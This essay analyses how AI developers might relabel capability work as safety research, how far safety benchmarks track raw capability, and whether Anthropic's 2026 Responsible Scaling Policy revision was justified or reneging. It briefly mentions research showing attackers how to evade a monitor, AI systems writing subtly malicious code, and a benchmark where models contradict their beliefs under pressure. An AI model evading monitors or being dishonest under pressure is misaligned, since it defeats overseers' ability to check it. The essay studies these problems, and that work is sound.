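Companies in other industries have relabeled spending when a target made it worthwhile. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied the tax returns of Chinese manufacturers. A government program taxed qualifying high-tech companies at 15%, compared with a standard rate of 33% before 2008 and 25% afterward. To qualify from 2008, small companies had to have research spending of at least 6% of sales, medium ones 4% and large ones 3%.

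Many companies reported research spending just above the threshold for their size. Chen and colleagues estimated that in 2011 the program raised research spending by 25% at large companies, 17% at medium ones and 10% at small ones. To find out how much of the increase was real, they looked at companies' other administrative expenses, because Chinese accounting lists research under the same heading. Those other expenses dropped sharply at the thresholds, suggesting that companies had moved them into the research category. They fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that relabeling accounted for 24.2% of reported research.

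At that rate, a developer that reported a safety share of 50% would actually have about 38%. The rate might not apply to AI. Chinese companies had to pass a special audit, and invoices from other businesses made it hard to invent expenses. Their target also applied to total research spending, whose boundary is clearer than the one between safety and capability research.

An auditor could detect relabeling by checking which categories of compute shrink when a safety target takes effect. If reliability work's share of compute falls by 20 percentage points in the same month that safety research's share rises by 20, and the same staff are running the same jobs, the developer has probably relabeled the jobs.

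Chen and colleagues also found that when relabeling is common, a threshold can encourage real research at a lower cost than a tax credit for every unit of research. With a threshold, officials can concentrate on the companies that claim to have passed it. Regulators of frontier AI would have few companies to watch, so they could examine each one closely.

Promised money can also fail to raise total spending on its purpose even when every label is accurate. Knight (2002), in *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-Out of State Government Spending*, studied US federal grants that states had to spend on highways. States that want more roads may both spend more of their own money and win more grants, which would hide any displacement. Knight therefore used differences in the political power of states' congressional delegations to isolate the effect of the grants. States cut their own highway spending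 so much that the grants produced little or no net increase in total highway spending.

Health aid may have a similar effect. *Public Financing of Health in Developing Countries* (Lu et al., 2010) compared governments' health budgets from 1995 to 2006 and estimated that for each dollar of health aid a government received, it spent $0.43 to $1.14 less of its own money on health. Aid to nongovernmental organizations was associated with higher government spending. Batniji and Bendavid (2012) reanalyzed the data and argued that the evidence of displacement was not robust, so this result is less certain than the highway result.

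An AI developer's accounts could hide the same kind of displacement if they count only some of its safety work. Suppose the developer raises its safety share, under a strict definition, from 6% to 16%, but takes 5 of the 10 added percentage points from mixed projects that also improved safety. The published share would be accurate, but part of the increase would have replaced safety work that the definition left out.

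### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A regulator might try to avoid these accounting problems by using models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of properties such as honesty or resistance to misuse. Ren and colleagues tested whether these scores can be distinguished from general ability.

They gave 26 chat models 12 capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then calculated the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between models, and used it as each model's capability score. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to be less safe. The table gives some of the results.

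| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages; researchers use it to study supervision of AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions about people | 33.2% |
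| GCG | It resists automatically generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability or training compute. A developer could therefore improve its scores on those benchmarks by training a larger model and describe the improvement as safety progress.

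The choice of formula can be enough to change the answer. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is

calibration error + a term that shrinks as answers become more accurate.

It had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. A measure based on the calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

These correlations compare different models, so they can't show whether a particular research project improved safety. A new technique might make one model more truthful without making it more capable, even though TruthfulQA scores usually rise with capability. Researchers can test for this by comparing the same underlying model with and without the technique. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep up this good practice under pressure. They report that Google DeepMind used one part of a bias test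 to measure safety, although the test's designers had included that part only for comparison.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers have since designed tests that better separate safety from general capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), from some of the same researchers, records a model's beliefs under neutral conditions and then tests whether it contradicts them under pressure. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them, so a developer could not improve its score on that test just by scaling up. The result supports the case for better benchmarks, but it doesn't show how much of any company's safety compute goes to problems of this kind.

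### The cost of each remedy

The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish their safety research, an idea it credits to Evan Hubinger. This avoids having to classify most of the research, because auditors check that the company has published the work, whatever kind it is. Suppose a capability project costs 2 and gives the company an advantage worth 5 as long as its rivals don't know the result. The company gains 3 if it keeps the project secret. If it has to publish, rivals can use the result too, so the advantage disappears and the company loses 2.

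If safety research must be published, companies may keep their best code out of it, which would make the research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors for further redactions, but auditors would make sure that any capability progress was still made public. Each exception makes it easier to study the company's real models, but also to conceal capability work.

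Companies would probably ask for many exceptions to a publication requirement. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so even evidence about risk can contain valuable secrets. Publication would also help foreign developers and might show attackers how to evade a monitor. It also doesn't ensure that the research is useful, because a company that can't keep useful results to itself may choose useless projects.

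Having outside reviewers classify research lets companies keep their secrets, but the reviewers must decide what each project is for, and they usually know less about it than the company does. Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capability work that still holds when companies reframe their projects to fit it. They reject the simplest one, which would count everything an AI company does as capability work, partly because companies need to be able to use the remaining compute to improve safety. They would ignore activities that use very little compute, to keep the reviewers' task manageable.

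Larsen and Dean suggest an inexpensive safeguard against honest mistakes. Each company would state explicitly, in a document that carries legal consequences if false, that it had not counted capability compute as something else. Its chief executive and board would then have a personal reason to check the classification before anyone outside did.

A third approach is to accept that safety research will have capability benefits and try to estimate them. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could confirm that compute went to safety research, estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its own models, and adjust the required share accordingly. Its main example assumes a spillover of one fifth, so a regulator would have to require about 31% to get 25% after subtracting the spillover.

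If the spillover were two fifths, the requirement would be about 42%. A disagreement over one uncertain estimate could therefore change the requirement by a tenth of a company's compute. Auditors would also need to see the company's most valuable ideas to judge their worth, which in some cases becomes clear only after the company has used them. Gan's results suggest that the estimate is still worth attempting, because capability spillovers change how burdensome a safety rule is and therefore which rules a regulator can feasibly impose.

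A regulator could instead judge results and ignore how the company labels its compute. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone. Relabeling research would not help a developer, because it could continue only after making real progress toward that ability.

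But someone would have to define the milestones, and no agreed test shows that a developer understands its models well enough. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, so a developer could make a model much more capable without changing that loss. Tests of results also become less useful over time. Ren and colleagues found that ANLI, a set of questions chosen to trip up earlier language models, had an 81.5% correlation with capability by 2024, though it may once have measured something distinct. A regulator that relied on fixed tests would have to keep replacing them, and at crunch time a test could become outdated within months.

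### Should mixed work count?

A strict definition of safety research may exclude some of the most valuable work. One candidate is scalable oversight, which seeks reliable ways to supervise AI systems on work that people don't fully understand. Supporters argue that people may have no other way to tell whether a superhuman system is writing subtly malicious code. Critics reply that the same methods supply the feedback a developer needs to build such a system, and that lie detectors and other monitors might catch the malicious code instead. Ren and colleagues present both arguments but aren't convinced by either. They found that two datasets common in this research mostly measure capability, but this doesn't prove that the research itself is unnecessary.

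If mixed work doesn't count, a developer may choose worse projects to meet its target. Suppose a mixed project would lower expected losses by 5, while a pure safety project using the same compute would lower them by 2. A developer short of its target would have a reason to choose the pure one.

This problem is less serious than it looks, because a developer is least likely to abandon safety work that also improves its products. The commercial benefit covers part of the cost, so the developer may do the work at crunch time even without a promise. A promise is more useful for research that no customer will pay for.

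A developer could therefore publish two safety shares, a narrow one that excludes mixed work and a broad one that includes it, and promise to raise the narrow one. With the sample disclosure's figures, the two would start at about 6% and 20%. If the developer promised to raise the narrow share by 10 points, it should also have to raise the broad share by 10 points, to 30%. Otherwise it could keep its promise by taking compute from mixed projects that were already making its models safer.

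## How can justified revision be told from opportunistic reneging?

A developer that relabels its research changes its promise without admitting it. If it instead rewrites the promise openly, it may be correcting a mistake or escaping a burden, and it can give the same explanation either way. An unchangeable promise would prevent the escape but also make any mistake permanent.

### Why some flexibility helps

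Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied a saver who expects to be tempted later but also expects to learn something useful. The saver first decides which later choices to leave open. Then the saver discovers how urgent spending is, a number θ. When planning ahead, the saver values a choice at

θ × (value of spending now) + (value of saving).

When the time comes, temptation multiplies the value of saving by β, as in Laibson's model. This temptation does harm because only the saver knows θ. If an outsider could verify θ, a contract could allow extra spending exactly when the need was real.

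A tempted saver with need θ makes the same choice as an untempted planner with need θ/β. Suppose β is 0.6 and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. A saver with a need of 0.75 then behaves like a planner with a need of 1.25, which is believable. But a saver with a need above 0.9 wants to spend more than the planner would have approved in any circumstances. Amador and colleagues write that only savers with needs below 0.9 can "make a case for their preferences".

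Their best arrangement always treats everyone above some level of need alike. In a wide range of cases, the saver can achieve this by setting a minimum level of saving. By their formula, the minimum in this example would bind whenever θ exceeded 0.64, or about 86% of the time. If temptation were weaker, with β at 0.9, it would bind about 27% of the time. For a developer, the equivalent is a minimum safety share, with free choice above it. A developer that expects stronger temptation at crunch time should set a higher minimum.

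### Escape clauses in the running example

Suppose the developer does not yet know C, the cost of reallocation. C has a 75% chance of being 8 and a 25% chance of being 20, so the expected cost is 11. As before, reallocation lowers the developer's own losses by 6, and being fully believed is worth 4. Suppose also that if people expect the developer to reallocate only 75% of the time, their belief is worth 75% as much, or 3.

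| Arrangement | Reallocates at 8 | Reallocates at 20 | Value of being believed | Expected net cost of reallocating | Expected exit fee | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing binds the developer | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rigid promise | Yes | Yes | 4 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| Exit if an auditor confirms the cost is 20 | Yes | No | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Exit for a fee of 3, with no questions asked | Yes | No | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
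| Exit that other people overlook | Yes | No | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The developer would not make the rigid promise, because it is worse for the developer than no promise. The promise becomes worth making if it includes an exit for the case where keeping it would be burdensome.

If no auditor can check the cost, a fee for leaving can replace the audit. Leaving saves the developer 2 when the cost is 8 and 14 when it is 20, so with a fee of 3 the developer would leave only when the cost is 20. Any fee between 2 and 14 separates the two cases, but if the fee is above 6, the developer would do better to promise nothing. The fee would also have to grow with the gain from leaving, for the same reason that a bond would.

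The fee is a pure loss to a developer with a good reason to leave, but paying it helps to show that the reason is real. Amador and colleagues thought the best arrangement could avoid this waste when θ had only two possible values. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected this result and another. It showed that the best arrangement can include waste even with two values, and can impose it even on the saver with the greatest need.

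The last row shows why an exit should be easy to see. If people believe the promise is rigid, the developer gains 1 more than it would from an openly conditional promise, so it has a reason to put the exit in small print.

In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Lohmann (1992) has a government appoint a strict central banker like Rogoff's but keep the power to dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. The government would accept that penalty in an extreme crisis, so the banker gives way before being dismissed. As Debelle and Fischer (1994) note in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, the bank then responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones. In the running example, suppose a strict safety authority would order reallocation whether it costs the developer 8 or 20, and the developer incurs a penalty of 3 for overruling the authority. The developer would accept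 the order at a cost of 8 and overrule it at a cost of 20. If the authority foresees this, it gives no order when the cost is 20, and the developer avoids the penalty of 3 as well.

Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that this works so well. The government has to choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of an override precisely. In the example, the developer would overrule the authority every time if doing so cost 1, and never if it cost 15. People will also disagree about which circumstances are extreme, so an opportunistic government can override the bank in ordinary times. A clause that let a developer suspend its pledge under "extreme competitive pressure" would have the same weakness.

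Mihov and Sibert propose a committee whose members serve overlapping terms. Some members always vote for zero inflation, others would like to inflate, and the public can't tell in advance which are which. A new member who would like to inflate may vote for zero at first to gain a reputation for toughness. That reputation is worth protecting when a shock is small, but often not when it is large, so the committee tends to respond to large shocks without a written trigger. The incentive to build a reputation depends on members expecting to vote again, but a committee might face only one important vote at crunch time.

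A developer could combine these approaches. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, favor a simple rule that outsiders can verify, with discretion for rare shocks that require action before policymakers can study them at length. A pledge could similarly list exit conditions that an auditor can check, such as a rival's test score, and set a fee for leaving on any other ground.

### An exit can suit the developer and hurt everyone else

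Suppose again that reallocation lowers total losses by 60, of which 6 are the developer's. When the cost to the developer is 20, reallocation is still worth 60 − 20 = 40 to society. An honest developer that uses its exit saves 20 − 6 = 14, while other people lose 54.

Using a published exit doesn't break the promise, because people knew about the exit when they decided how far to trust the developer. But it isn't a justified revision either, since nothing has shown that the promise no longer serves its purpose. A revision would be justified if, for example, researchers discovered that the promised work would lower everyone's losses by only 5. Spending even 8 on it would then be a mistake for society as well as for the developer.

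A fee of 54 would make the developer bear the whole loss that its exit causes. The developer would then never leave, which makes the promise rigid and worth −1 to it. No developer would volunteer for such a fee, so only a law could impose it.

### Does an early promise need much flexibility?

Developers could argue that they need a generous exit clause because nobody yet knows how well safety research works. Gan's test of fixed shares shows how much that ignorance matters. In it, a regulator chooses one constant split of a lab's compute in advance, without knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. In some, safety research is a quarter or half as productive as in the main scenario. In others, its results apply less well to stronger models, danger continues after the 18-month period, or safety work also advances capabilities.

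The split must not delay any capability by more than 12 months. It must also keep customers' losses within a limit, which in the main comparison is 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. Gan searched 11,804 splits for the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much higher the chance of catastrophe is than under the best constant split that someone who knew the truth could choose.

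If customers can use all the compute that capability research eventually frees, the chosen split is 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety research and 35.5% for customers. In the ten cases where safety work does not advance capabilities, regret is at most 0.15 percentage points under the 11.5% limit, whether or not customers can use the freed compute. Regret stays below 0.3 points under looser limits. When Gan also varied other assumptions, such as the length of the period, the largest regret was 1.13 points.

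Not knowing how productive safety research is does little harm in these cases, because the regulator knows in advance which splits are feasible and their ranking hardly changes with that productivity. The regret can reach 5.9 points when safety compute also speeds up capability research, at a fifth of the rate of ordinary capability compute. Safety work then delays capabilities less and harms customers less, so a regulator who knew this would put more compute into it. The one discovery that produces high regret from a fixed share in Gan's tests is therefore a reason to raise the share, and a developer could not validly cite it as a reason to cut safety research.

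A split with low regret can still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main scenario, the chosen split lowers the chance of catastrophe from 97.9% to 96.8%, and no other feasible split in the search does better. Gan's regulator also minimizes danger within fixed limits, so the exercise doesn't test whether such a small improvement is worth what must be given up for it. It also compares only constant shares for a single obedient lab. The result weakens the argument that uncertainty alone requires a loose promise, but it can't show how tightly to bind a developer that faces real rivals.

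### Six tests

These six questions can help outsiders judge a change to a promise.

| Question | Suggests justified revision | Suggests opportunistic reneging |
|---|---|---|
| Did the promise name the reason in advance? | It lists the reason as an exit | The reason first appears when the burden does |
| Is the reason new information? | Nobody could have known it at the time | The developer expected the pressure |
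| Who judged the reason? | Someone who gains nothing from the change | The executives who wanted relief |
| When did the developer announce the change? | Before the duty fell due | Afterward, or never |
| What replaced the duty? | Something that limits the same danger about as well | A goal, a report or nothing |
| Would the developer accept the reason from a rival? | Yes, and it says so | Only for itself |

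Foreseeing a pressure counts against the developer mainly when the developer left it out of the promise, because people then had no chance to consider it when deciding how much to trust the promise. The first two questions can therefore be compatible, even though any reason the developer names in advance is one it foresaw.

Developers could prepare for some of these tests. A clause broad enough to cover any competition would satisfy the first, and a developer that expected trouble could satisfy the fourth by announcing its change early. The questions about the judge and the replacement are harder to prepare for, since they require the developer to give up some control or accept another real constraint. The fourth test still helps catch silent changes. OpenAI, for example, never announced a revision of its 20% pledge but later described the pledge as covering AI safety in general.

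### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Like a reallocation pledge, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised a sacrifice that would be required once models became dangerous. The first version, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready. The company later described the policy as a public promise not to build or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organization GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

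The policy always allowed for exceptions. In the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund note that this broader exception was in a footnote.

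Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended the pledge to pause on February 24 and divided the old commitments into two groups. Anthropic would keep some, including its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals did. It turned others into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model.

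The new version also changed what Anthropic promises about automated research. Under the old version, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. That duty would have applied to much the same period as a pledge to redirect AI research labor to safety. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If a model reaches that threshold, Anthropic promises only to pursue the relevant goals on its safety roadmap.

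Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company also thought the old policy gave it a reason not to announce that a model had reached a threshold, because the announcement could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. And it now considered specifying safeguards for far-off capabilities "overly rigid".

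Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gives a personal defense of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. But he concedes that readers could easily get the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but came to see it more favorably. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would put it behind its rivals. It could keep the pledge and use the exit, which would tempt it to claim that its own models added little to the danger. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they would rather a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it won't follow.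 They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

Critics can reply that the pledge was most valuable in the situation Anthropic used to justify dropping it. A developer rarely needs a promise to pause when its rivals are pausing too. The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake* argues that a pause controlled by the company itself becomes negotiable when competition makes it most necessary. Williams and Freund partly agree. They think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted governments to act, and they expect a report admitting to unacceptable risk to have less effect.

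Critics also raise the issue of trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists commitments that Anthropic abandoned, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asks how far the company broke its promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding. If people joined the company or trusted it because they thought the pledge was binding, Anthropic was like the developer in the last row of the table, which gets full credit for a conditional promise.

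### What the tests suggest

Anthropic passes the first test only in part. For the 16 months before February 2026, its policy had listed a rival's weaker safeguards as a possible reason to lower its own. But the 2023 version had allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, and people who had relied on it had no say when Anthropic broadened the exceptions. The newer clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards after a particular event, but in 2026 Anthropic withdrew the general pledge instead of invoking the clause.

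The argument from competition does badly on the second test. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early post in favor of such policies, warned that companies were unlikely to adopt them universally. Another early article, quoted by a reader in the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, said that voluntary commitments and even regulation "could be too hard to enforce across the board". Anthropic's own exit shows that it also foresaw the problem.

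Some of its other reasons were newer. Anthropic had learned how much work its existing safeguards took, and Karnofsky says the highest level of security isn't currently possible for anyone. It had also seen how thresholds could discourage honest reporting. These are good reasons to redesign the thresholds and withdraw an impossible security target, but they do much less to justify dropping the pause. When a safeguard is harder to build than expected, a promise not to proceed without it becomes harder to keep, but the danger is no smaller.

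Anthropic's announcement calls the policy a "voluntary framework", and the company itself decided that the pledge no longer made sense. This also counts against Anthropic, because it was the developer that would have had to pause. The decision would have been easier to trust if an independent party had found that a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

On timing, the evidence mostly favors Anthropic. It announced the change openly, kept its existing safeguards, and weakened only its promises about future ones. By its later estimate, Claude led less than 1% of its AI research in February 2026, so a model that could fully automate a junior researcher's job was probably some way off. But the new version took effect the day Anthropic announced it, so nobody had time to object beforehand. Outsiders also depended on Anthropic to say whether a model had reached a threshold,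 and the company had just explained why it might be reluctant to say that one had.

To replace the pause, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, covering internal models if they pose significant extra risk. If its case for proceeding relies partly on adding little danger to what rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. It will also try to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. These measures give outsiders more information. But Anthropic sets the roadmap's goals itself, says they are not hard commitments, and needs outside review of its reports only in narrow circumstances. The measures are not an equivalent safeguard to the pause because none of them obliges Anthropic to stop.

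Anthropic's result on the last test is mixed. It applies its recommendations to every developer, and has since said it would expect to pause if its rivals did, so it is not asking for an exception. But any rival that considers itself responsible could make the same argument about falling behind, and if each accepts it from the others, none has to pause. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports.

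Timing therefore favors justified revision, the first and last tests give mixed results, and the judge and the replacement point toward reneging. On the second test, the reasons for redesigning the thresholds favor justified revision, but the reasons for ending the pause do not. The central change was closer to opportunistic reneging than to justified revision, even if everyone involved was sincere, because it responded to pressure that Anthropic had expected. Still, it would be wrong to call the whole revision a broken promise, since the text had included an exit from the beginning.

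Anthropic had more choices than the three that Williams and Freund compare. It could have kept the pause and let an outside body decide whether a rival's conduct justified an exit, or attached a penalty to leaving. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or investment for the goals on its roadmap. Amador and colleagues recommend this kind of floor, and it would have been much less demanding than a pause. Anthropic has kept revising the policy, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. It publishes recent versions with the changes marked, so outsiders can at least ask the same six questions about each revision.
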